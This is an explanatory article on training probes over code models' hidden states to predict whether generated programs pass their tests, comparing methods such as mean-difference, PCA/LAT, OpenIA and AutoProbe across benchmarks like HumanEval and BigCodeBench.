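# Probing code-generating models' activations for bugs in their own code

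## Background: generated code, hidden states and probes

Large language models write a growing share of the world's software, and some of it is wrong. While a model produces a program, it also computes long lists of numbers that never appear in its output. Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers. For generated code, that property is usually whether the program works. A reliable probe would flag likely failures with little computation, before anyone runs a test. It would also show that the model's internal computation contains information about failure, even when there is no sign of it in the model's answer.

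One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, shows why such a warning would be useful. The task asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements at even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compare two candidate programs. The correct one checks every position and every value. The other adds up the odd numbers at positions one, three, five and so on, so it returns 1 for the same list. The wrong program is tidy, has sensible variable names and runs without an error message. CodeLlama 7B, an open code model from Meta, assigns it a higher probability than the correct one. Prompting the model for a confidence rating did not put the correct program first either.

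This mistake is easy to make, because a person who counts from one would call those positions even. HumanEval's full prompt includes worked examples that rule this reading out, but they do not always help. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated that a single attempt by their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had a 0.17 chance of passing the tests for this task. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, warns that any check that relies on output probabilities can miss faulty code of this kind, because the model may produce it with high confidence.

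### How a model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a function of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred of these rounds, and none of them executes the code.

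Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similarly built layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In every layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes the result. Both steps add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call that vector the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, write the process as

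h(l, s) = f_l( h(l−1, s), context_s )

where l is the layer, s the token, f_l the operation that layer l performs, and context_s the information drawn from other tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the newest token's hidden state by a matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

CodeLlama 7B has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. Generating a hundred-token function therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, but the reader of the program sees only the hundred chosen tokens.

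Information flows only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at the prompt's last token can draw on the whole problem but none of the program. The state at the program's last token can draw on both. The choice of token and layer, called the read-out position, therefore limits what a probe can detect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models answer yes-or-no questions, places its probe at the last prompt token because the model produces its next token from the state at that position.

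### What a probe does

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. Researchers collect hidden states from many programs whose outcome they know and adjust w and b until p is high for working programs and low for faulty ones. They do not change the language model. w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the states of passing programs tend to lie further along it. Logistic regression, the formula above, is the most common of several ways to find such a correctness direction.

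Probes are deliberately kept simple because a powerful classifier can memorise its training examples, and its success is then weak evidence about the hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes randomly assigned labels that only memorisation could reproduce. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, whereas non-linear probes often did well on both. A linear probe over thousands of dimensions can still overfit, though, and a benchmark such as HumanEval has only 164 problems, so results are weak evidence unless they come from problems that the probe did not see in training.

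Probing also requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell online access to models do not normally provide. Bui and colleagues included only models with open weights, and nearly all work on code has had to do the same.

### Tests as labels

Researchers have trained probes on three properties of generated code: whether it compiles, whether it is correct, and whether it is free of a particular type of security flaw. Correctness is the most studied. A candidate, meaning one program sampled from a model for a given problem, counts as correct if it passes every test in the benchmark's suite. The type of security flaw is usually one listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue. A program can have some of these properties and lack others. The faulty HumanEval program above still runs, and a program can pass all its tests but let an attacker read a database,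 because ordinary tests check what happens with expected inputs.

Code suits this research mainly because it can be tested. A test suite can check thousands of programs without a human judge and gives the same result each time, whereas whether a sentence is true can depend on facts that are hard to check and on how a judge reads the wording. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution would be a poor substitute for testing, since two very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that programs that behaved differently from the reference solution often scored higher on textual similarity to it than programs that behaved identically.

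The labels still contain errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines a ChatGPT program for another HumanEval task, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which does not preserve order, yet it passed all the original tests. Liu and colleagues generated new inputs that made HumanEval's test suite 80 times larger, and measured pass rates across 26 models fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on the number of attempts allowed. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

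A probe trained on such labels learns to predict whether a program passes the test suite, which is close to predicting whether the program is correct only if the suite is thorough. A weak suite can make a good probe look worse than it is, because the probe may be right when it disagrees with the tests. A weak suite can also make a probe look better than it is, if the probe learns to recognise the kind of incorrect program that passes the tests.

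### Measures and benchmarks

Most studies report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a passing program, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two passing programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failing programs score 0.6 and 0.2. The passing program scores higher in three of the four pairs of one passing and one failing program, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

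Plain accuracy misleads when one outcome dominates. The smallest model that Bui and colleagues studied produced 2,092 correct and 15,237 incorrect programs on DevEval, a set of tasks from existing software projects. A classifier that rejected every program would be right 88 percent of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC ignores calibration, so a probe may rank programs perfectly and still give a score of 0.6 to programs that always fail. It also normally compares candidates for different problems, so a score that tracked only problem difficulty could do well. Within-problem AUROC removes that advantage by comparing only candidates for the same problem.

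A different measure, pass@k, describes the code-writing model. It is the probability that at least one of k candidates for a problem passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n candidates, counting the number c that pass, and averaging

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 10 candidates pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92.

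A version of Codex tuned on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5 percent when tests were used to pick from a hundred candidates. The gap between those two figures explains much of the practical interest in probes. Picking the candidate with the highest average token probability, which needs no tests, solved 44.5 percent. Newer models score far higher, but a user without a test suite still has to choose among candidates.

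Five benchmarks recur in the literature:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP+ has 378 beginner-level Python tasks and, according to its maintainers at EvalPlus, 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP collection.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical tasks whose solutions call software libraries.
- LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles and, as *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains, keeps adding new ones to limit contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data.
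- SWE-bench, which *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced, has 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, and the model must edit the project's existing code.

LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench differ enough that *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) uses transfer between them to test whether a probe's performance carries over to a different kind of programming.

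### From trivia questions to programs

Belinkov traces probes to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties. Work on predicting a model's own mistakes draws heavily on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). This group at Anthropic trained models to estimate the probability that they would get a question right, before they wrote any answer. For each question, the group sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the training target.

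Kadavath and colleagues included code among their tasks. On Python functions collected from GitHub, the largest model's estimates reached an AUROC of 0.881 when the training data included such functions, and 0.687 when it consisted only of trivia questions. However, they trained the whole model, so their results do not show how well a probe would work on an unchanged one. They also recognized that the classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, which suggests that the classifiers learned something besides general difficulty.

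Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used linear probes on unchanged models, across ten datasets of factual, reasoning and classification questions, none of them about code. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for one Mistral model. The best score based on output probabilities reached 0.75. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories of question that the model usually got wrong, which is the finding behind the paper's title. However, probes trained on one dataset rarely beat output probabilities on another, except where the two called for similar skills.

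Researchers have tested probes on arithmetic, which has exact answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports that, for three-digit additions, simple probes could decode both the model's output and the correct sum from its hidden states, even when the two differed. It also reports that error detectors built on the same hidden states were over 90 percent accurate.

Studies of code followed in 2025. Bui and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem from five open models and found that probes on the hidden states outperformed classifiers given only the finished code. Ribeiro and Devanbu derived a direction by contrasting the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. In all four models they tried, including CodeLlama, this direction picked out the correct program more often than the model's output probabilities did.

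### Decodable and used

An accurate probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. It does not show that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Even if the probe detects the property itself, later layers may not use it.

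To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe can read, researchers remove or alter that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this on a task close to programming, closing nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read from the hidden states how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the directions that the probes had found made almost no difference to performance. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point. The models were tiny, with only two layers, and further interventions suggested that the nesting information does play some part in directing attention.

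*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split in a language model judging factual statements. The paper breaks the probe's direction into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used often flipped the model's answer, while removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's answer.

A developer deciding which programs to test first needs only a signal that correlates with failure, provided the correlation holds on new code. The stronger claim, that a model in some sense registers its own bug, requires evidence that changing the hidden state along the correctness direction changes what the model writes or how it judges the program.

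## How a probe for code correctness is built

Once labelled programs are available, a probe for code correctness is quick to build. Ribeiro and Devanbu report that fitting one and choosing its layer took 3.75 seconds on average. But its accuracy depends on which programs the researchers compare, how they word the prompt, which token and layer they read, and how they turn hidden states into a direction. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with many combinations of these choices. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, accuracy on BigCodeBench ranged from 36 to 77 percent, even when the fitting and test data both came from that benchmark.

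### Collecting programs and hidden states

Building a probe starts with collecting programs that pass their tests and programs that fail them. Bui and colleagues sampled both kinds from the models they were probing. Ribeiro and Devanbu used each benchmark's reference solution as the passing program and took the failing ones from other models. On BigCodeBench they kept the 457 tasks on which Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed. HumanEval is easier, so they sampled ten programs per task from each of three small models and kept the 151 tasks with at least three failures. The probe then had to pick out the passing program for each task from a set that also held three plausible failures. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

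Researchers run the candidates against the benchmark's tests to label them as passing or failing. Ribeiro and Devanbu assumed that the reference solutions were correct. Liu and colleagues found that most, but not all, of HumanEval's reference solutions are.

Next, the researchers replay each program by giving the model the task and the finished program as a single text. They record the hidden states without having the model generate anything. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so replaying a program produces the same states as writing it did, apart from rounding, if the prompt is the same. Replay also works for code that the model did not write. From each run, the researchers store one vector per layer, usually the hidden state at the last token or the average over the program's tokens.

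The researchers then divide the data by problem, so all the programs for one task stay together. Ribeiro and Devanbu used 10 percent of the tasks to fit a direction, 10 percent to choose a layer and 80 percent for testing, and repeated this with ten different divisions. Each task in the fitting group supplied one pair, made up of the reference solution and one failing program, which gave only 46 pairs on BigCodeBench and 15 on HumanEval.

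If the passing programs come from the benchmark and the failing ones from language models, a direction might separate them by style rather than by correctness. The two sources do seem to differ. When Ribeiro and Devanbu picked the BigCodeBench candidate with the highest average token probability, they found the reference solution only 5 to 6 percent of the time, far less often than by guessing. To remove the difference in source, they also used directions fitted on BigCodeBench to rank ten programs that each model had written itself. In all four models, the top-ranked program passed slightly less often than a randomly chosen one. The gaps were three to eight tasks out of 367, too small to show that the directions are worse than chance, but the large advantage seen in the four-way task did not appear. On HumanEval the same comparison gave mixed results, with a clear gain for Qwen and a loss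 for OpenCoder 8B.

### Three ways to fit a direction

Suppose the stored hidden states are h₁ to hₙ, with labels yᵢ equal to 1 for passing programs and 0 for failing ones. In logistic regression, p = σ(w · h + b), the squeezing function is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If pᵢ is the resulting probability for program i, fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

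The sum penalises the probe for giving the true label a low probability, and the penalty grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Regularisation matters because 30 programs are far too few to determine thousands of weights, so some combination of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

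The mean-difference method needs no such optimisation. It subtracts the average hidden state of the failing programs from that of the passing programs:

v = mean(h of passing programs) − mean(h of failing programs)

The resulting direction reflects everything that differs on average between the two groups. If passing programs tend to be shorter, for instance, the direction also reflects length.

The third method is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness, and named by analogy with brain scans. LAT takes pairs of hidden states, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and d̄ is the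 average difference, then

v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

Subtracting d̄ is called centring. The reasoning behind LAT is that if the two members of a pair differ mainly in one concept, that concept should account for most of the variation among the differences. Zou and colleagues also rescale the differences before applying PCA. They found that 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough.

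PCA identifies a line through the space of hidden states but does not determine which end of the line corresponds to passing programs. A few labelled examples settle that by fixing a sign s, either +1 or −1. The score of a new program x is then the projection of its hidden state onto the direction:

score(x) = s · ( h(x) · v ) / ‖v‖

The same formula works for the mean difference, where s is always +1 because the difference already points towards passing programs. The score has no natural cut-off between passing and failing, so Ribeiro and Devanbu use it only to compare candidates for the same task. Logistic regression gives a probability, so it can also be used on a single program.

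### Why the order of subtraction matters

LAT can miss a difference that the mean-difference method finds easily. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two passing programs lie at (2,1) and (3,2), and two failing programs lie at (1,2) and (0,1). The passing programs average (2.5, 1.5) and the failing ones (0.5, 1.5), so the mean difference is (2,0). Projecting onto that direction separates the two groups perfectly, with the passing programs scoring 2 and 3 and the failing ones 1 and 0.

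If LAT pairs (2,1) with (1,2) and (3,2) with (0,1), and always subtracts the failing program from the passing one, the differences are (1,−1) and (3,1). Their average, (2,0), is the direction that separates the two groups, but centring removes it. This leaves (−1,−1) and (1,1), so PCA returns the direction (1,1). Along this direction, the passing program at (2,1) and the failing program at (1,2) have the same score. Changing the sign does not help, because it only reverses the ranking.

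Reversing the second pair solves the problem. The differences become (1,−1) and (−3,−1), with an average of (−1,−1). Subtracting this average leaves (2,0) and (−2,0), and PCA returns (1,0), the same direction as the mean difference before the reversal.

In general, let μ be the average of the passing-minus-failing differences and Σ their covariance matrix. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, centring removes μ, and PCA finds the main direction of Σ. If a random half of the pairs is reversed, the average difference is close to zero, so centring removes little. PCA then finds the main direction of approximately Σ + μμᵀ, which includes the difference between the groups. A fixed order can still work if pairs vary mainly in how far apart their two members lie along the correctness direction, but they may not.

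bamdad's *Two bugs in repeng* describes a version of this fault in an open-source library that extracts directions from hidden states using PCA. When every pair had the same positive example, the direction the library returned at every layer was identical to the main direction of variation among the negative examples alone, so it did not capture the concept at all. Directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.98 for mean differences computed from the same halves.

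Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing examples at random for concepts such as truthfulness, so either kind can come first. For behaviours such as lying, they multiply every other difference by −1. Ribeiro and Devanbu centre their differences but do not specify the order of subtraction. The order is also missing from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper and from the guide to the earlier paper's code, sanadlab's *Representation Engineering for Source Code*. It is therefore unclear whether a fixed order contributed to the weaker results that both groups obtained with PCA.

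### The prompt and the read-out position

Before replaying a program, researchers have to decide what text to put around it. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the framing, and they compare three kinds:

- A neutral framing contains only the task and the program.
- A concept framing also tells the model to consider how correct the code is, and ends with an unfinished sentence: "The amount of correctness in the code is".
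- A function framing begins by asking for a correct or an incorrect implementation, and then gives the task and a program of that kind.

A neutral framing tests whether the hidden states reflect correctness when the prompt doesn't mention it. A concept framing prompts the model to assess the code, and a function framing prompts it to act in a particular way. The function framing is suitable only for fitting, because its instruction reveals whether the program is correct. Researchers can choose the framings for fitting and testing separately, so the three options for fitting and two for testing give six combinations.

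The framing also changes what the last token is. The text ends with the program under a neutral or function framing, but under a concept framing it ends with the word "is", where the model is about to produce a rating. A probe on the last token therefore reads quite different states in the two cases, even though the description of the method sounds the same.

The main alternative is to average the hidden states over all the program's tokens. This avoids relying on a single final state, but it can dilute the effect of a fault that changes only a few tokens. Averaging should work best for properties that affect the whole program, which could include correctness but also coding style.

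### Comparing 576 configurations

Ribeiro and colleagues used the same four models as the earlier study: the general-purpose Mistral 7B and three code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeLlama 7B and OpenCoder 8B. They tested every combination of two methods (PCA and mean difference, but not logistic regression), two read-out positions (last token and average), three framings for fitting, two for testing, three sources of fitting data and two test benchmarks. Across the four models, that makes 576 configurations. The results below are from the third of these in which the fitting and test data come from the same benchmark. The rest measure transfer from other data, where accuracy was usually lower.

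The mean difference was generally better than PCA. Averaged over all models, framings and read-out positions, it chose the correct program 56.7 percent of the time on BigCodeBench and 52.8 percent on HumanEval. The two methods together averaged 52 and 50 percent, which implies about 47 percent for PCA on both benchmarks. No other design choice had the same best option on both. The mean difference is also simpler to compute than PCA.

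The best read-out position depended on the benchmark. With the mean difference and a neutral framing, averaging over the program gave 71 to 77 percent accuracy on BigCodeBench across the four models, while the last token gave only 48 to 54 percent. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65 to 75 percent compared with 50 to 64 percent for the average. Pooling the two benchmarks would hide this difference because the opposite effects cancel out. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in accuracy among the choices that produced it, attributed less than 1 percent of the variation to the read-out position in the pooled results, but 20 percent on BigCodeBench alone.

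Ribeiro and colleagues do not establish why the order reverses. The BigCodeBench result would make sense if the average reflected stylistic differences between reference solutions and model-written programs, since style runs through a whole program. Their second experiment fits this explanation, because directions fitted on pairs that differed only by one inserted fault did worse than guessing on the BigCodeBench task. However, HumanEval also contrasts reference solutions with model-written failures, and averaging did worse there, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

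The effect of framing depends on the combination used for fitting and testing. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction fitted with the concept framing and read at the last token reached 63 to 69 percent accuracy when the test prompt also used the concept framing, but only 37 to 55 percent with a neutral test prompt. This is probably because the last token is part of a question about correctness in the concept framing and part of the program in the neutral one. A mismatch did not always lower accuracy, however. On HumanEval, fitting with the concept framing and testing with the neutral one produced the highest accuracy for Qwen, 79.4 percent, but only 45.5 percent for Mistral.

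The choice of model also accounted for much more of the variation on HumanEval (51 percent) than on BigCodeBench (11 percent). The best configuration varied by model on HumanEval, but on BigCodeBench all four models did best with mean difference, averaged read-out, and neutral framing for both fitting and testing.

These top scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of 24 combinations of method, position and framing, selected using the test results. A developer who had to choose beforehand might pick a worse one. The agreement among the four models makes it less likely that the top combination on BigCodeBench came out best by luck, but there is no similar evidence for HumanEval. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend using the mean difference and choosing the read-out position and framing on validation data, separately for each model and benchmark.

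The comparison also includes Ribeiro and Devanbu's earlier configuration, which used PCA, the last token, a neutral framing for fitting and a concept framing for testing. Its accuracy on BigCodeBench was about 40 to 43 percent across the four models, compared with the 50 to 56 percent they had reported. On HumanEval, accuracy fell by 2 points for OpenCoder and by 7 for CodeLlama.

The difference in accuracy most likely comes from a change in how the prompts were built. The earlier code joined the pieces into a plain string, and sanadlab's guide has users add the markers for the user's and the assistant's turns by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues built their prompts in a structured way and, for the neutral framing, used a chat template, which inserts the markers that a particular model expects. They report reproducing the earlier accuracies in a separate check, which suggests that the original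 numbers were not a mistake, but they do not name the prompt format as the cause of the difference. If it is the cause, a formatting change that left the task and the program unchanged lowered accuracy on BigCodeBench by 8 to 17 points.

### Choosing a layer

Fitting produces a separate direction for each layer. To choose a layer, Ribeiro and colleagues test each direction on the validation pairs and keep the layer whose direction most often scores the passing program higher than the failing one. If layers tie, they take the deepest. Ties are likely on HumanEval, where 15 validation pairs allow only 16 possible results, about 7 percentage points apart.

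Some papers also report the accuracy of whichever layer does best on the test set. That number is an upper bound, since nobody using the probe on new code would know which layer to pick. It reflects luck as well as any real advantage of the chosen layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the direction from each is no better than guessing. On 121 four-way choices, a single layer's accuracy would typically fall within about 4 points of 25 percent. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 33 percent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so luck inflates the result by less than this in practice.

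The measured gaps are often larger than this. In the earlier study, OpenCoder reached 44.0 percent on HumanEval with the layer chosen on validation data and 56.5 percent with the best test layer. For the mean-difference directions in the later study, the average gap was about 5 points on BigCodeBench and 9 on HumanEval. Directions fitted on synthetic tasks averaged 21.5 percent on BigCodeBench, which is worse than guessing. With the best test layer they averaged 40.5 percent, which on its own would suggest that the probe worked.

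The same gap appears outside code. In one experiment with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Zou and colleagues used the same six example questions for fitting and validation. The model scored 54.2 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 64.2 percent with the layer that did best on that test.

The best-layer figure helps explain a low validated figure. If the best-layer figure is high, the hidden states contain a usable direction and the difficulty is finding the right layer. If it is also low, the direction itself is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues report both figures for this reason and treat the validated one as their main result. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, instead have the probe learn which hidden states to read.

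### Controls

A probe can score well on new problems for trivial reasons, and researchers use several controls to rule some of these out. One is to shuffle the labels. With paired data, researchers randomly swap which program in each pair counts as passing, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Doing this many times shows the range of scores to expect when the labels carry no information. AUROC should average 0.5. If the average is clearly higher, information about the test problems has probably leaked into the fitting or the choice of layer.

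Shuffling is particularly useful for the four-way task, because the true baseline there may not be 25 percent. If the three failing programs resemble one another and the reference solution stands apart, a random direction will tend to rank the reference solution either first or last, and so will pick it close to half the time. Shuffling the labels would reveal this higher baseline, but not whether a probe trained on the real labels had learned style instead of correctness, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to both.

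Another control is to limit the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a single linear direction partly for this reason. The mean difference is especially restrictive because the two averages fully determine it. Zou and colleagues nevertheless warn that directions fitted by PCA on small samples can be inaccurate. In a small fraction of their runs, accuracy was far below average, which they attribute to samples that happened to differ in some superficial feature.

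Dividing the data by problem also prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising problems it was fitted on. Suppose a researcher samples ten programs for each problem and randomly assigns individual programs to the fitting and test groups. If nine of the ten programs for an easy problem pass, most of those in the fitting group will have passed. A probe that has learned to recognise the problem can then predict that its remaining programs will pass too, without detecting anything about the code. Keeping all ten programs in one group prevents this. In the four-way task, recognising the problem would not help, because all the candidates are for the same problem, but dividing by problem still ensures that no reference solution from the fitting group appears in the test group.

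For tasks taken from real software projects, splitting the data by problem may not be enough. Two tasks from the same repository can share files, naming conventions and libraries, and the model may consistently do better on one project than another. Keeping each repository entirely in the training set or the test set prevents the probe from relying on those similarities, but it can still learn that certain kinds of problem are hard in any repository.

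## Reading correctness from code the model has written

Ribeiro and Devanbu's probes ranked several programs for the same task, but a developer often has only one program and wants to know whether it works. Bui and colleagues built a probe for that situation, called OpenIA. It reads one hidden state per program, from the last layer at the last token of the model's response, and predicts whether the program passes its tests. Models often follow their code with a sentence or two of explanation, so the last token may come after the program. The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers, which can fit patterns that a linear probe cannot.

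### One hidden state per program

Bui and colleagues tested OpenIA on DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama, each in two sizes, and on Magicoder 7B. The models wrote ten programs for each task in HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on vectors that two small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, produced from the text of the finished programs.

When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, OpenIA was 73 to 79 percent accurate. It beat the better of the two text classifiers by 5 to 11 percentage points for the DeepSeek and Code Llama models, and by less for Magicoder. A gap of 5 to 11 points would matter in practice, but it may not come entirely from the model's internal computation. The text classifiers received only the program, so they could not detect when well-written code solved the wrong problem, whereas the hidden state at the last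 token can also draw on the task description.

The results were weaker when the group trained the probe on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Accuracy was 65 percent for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and 56 percent for Magicoder. Accepting every program would have been more accurate, because 79 percent and 73 percent of those models' HumanEval programs pass. For the other three models, the probe was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than accepting or rejecting every program, whichever was better. The signal may still be present where accuracy is low, because a cut-off fitted on MBPP may be wrong for HumanEval. AUROC would have settled this because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, but the group reports only accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

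On DevEval, whose tasks come from existing software projects, accuracy is much higher, at 75 to 86 percent, but for every model it is within three points of what rejecting every program would achieve, because between 75 and 88 percent of the programs fail. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, only partly corrects for this, because the group calculates it separately for passing and failing programs and then averages the two, weighted by how common each is. For Code Llama 7B, 80 percent of the programs fail, so a classifier that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89 on the failing programs and 0 on the passing ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.71. OpenIA scored 0.79, so it recognised some of the working programs, while CodeT5+ scored 0.71, the same as rejecting everything.

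The paper's claimed threefold improvement on DevEval similarly depends on the choice of baseline. For DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, OpenIA's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.27 for the model's own verdicts on its code, but the CodeT5+ classifier also scored 0.83.

Bui and colleagues also break down the errors in Code Llama 7B's HumanEval programs by type. F1 was lowest, at 0.73, for programs that crashed by reading past the end of a list. They suggest that such crashes depend on the input and therefore leave less of a trace in the hidden states than, say, an undefined variable. However, this category contains only faulty programs, so false alarms are impossible, precision is always 1, and F1 equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is the share of faulty programs that the probe caught. A score of 0.73 means that the probe caught 11 of the 19 programs in this category. At the rate for ordinary wrong answers, about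 70 percent, it would have caught 13, and a difference of two programs is too small to support the explanation. By the same formula, the score of 0.75 for passing programs means that the probe recognized about 60 percent of them and wrongly flagged roughly 40 percent.

### Weighing several hidden states

One MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama 7B, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same faulty function, which checks for a sum of two squares. OpenIA classified Code Llama's version as incorrect and the other two as correct. Vu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on OpenIA, attribute the difference to the fixed read-out position, since the responses ended with different explanatory text. One example cannot establish the cause, but it shows that the last token may have little to do with the code.

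Their alternative, AutoProbe, reads many hidden states and learns how much weight to give each one:

1. It takes the hidden states at four tokens: the first and last of the whole response, and the first and last of the code. It reads them at every k-th layer. With 32 layers and k = 4, that makes 8 layers and 32 hidden states per program.
2. It gives each hidden state hᵢ a score, aᵢ = w · hᵢ + b, using the same w and b for all of them.
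3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Three hidden states with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It multiplies each hidden state by its weight, zᵢ = αᵢhᵢ.
5. It combines the weighted states into a single vector, for example by adding them up or by taking the largest value in each dimension.
6. It passes that vector to a classifier, which predicts the label.

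Training adjusts the scoring weights and the classifier together, so hidden states that improve the predictions gain weight. The scoring formula uses the values in each hidden state, not its layer or token position, so the weights given to hidden states can differ between programs.

Vu and colleagues tested the weighting on Code Gemma 7B and MBPP, where accuracy was 76 percent with learned weights and 70 percent with equal ones. Taking the largest value in each dimension gave 79 percent, and logistic regression did as well as a neural network. The test set contained only about 50 tasks with ten programs each, so the six-point gain from learned weights is suggestive, and differences of two or three points mean little.

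The main experiments cover six models and three labels. A program "runs" if the Python interpreter executes it successfully, which is the study's version of compiling. It counts as secure if the static analysers Bandit and CodeQL find no flaw. The third label, passing tests, is the same as OpenIA's. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, calculated from the study's counts of generated programs.

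| Label and type of task | Constant answer | CodeT5+ classifier | OpenIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, standalone | 89.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| Runs, software project | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| Passes tests, standalone | 63.6 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| Passes tests, software project | 81.6 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| Secure | 61.3 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 87.3 |

AutoProbe predicts whether standalone programs run with 96 percent accuracy for two models. This is the highest figure in the table but among the least informative, because 96 percent of those models' programs do run. AutoProbe does better than always giving the same answer for only two of the six models, Code Llama 13B and Code Gemma. In software projects, more than half of the programs fail to run, so the labels are better balanced and AutoProbe's 4-point lead over OpenIA is more meaningful, though 66.5 percent accuracy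 is still weak.

In predicting test results, AutoProbe scores 4 points higher than OpenIA on standalone tasks, but with DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder it still does worse than accepting everything. In software projects, its average accuracy is the same as that of a constant answer. Its average weighted F1 there is 0.78, compared with about 0.73 for rejecting everything, so it does learn something, but OpenIA already reaches 0.77.

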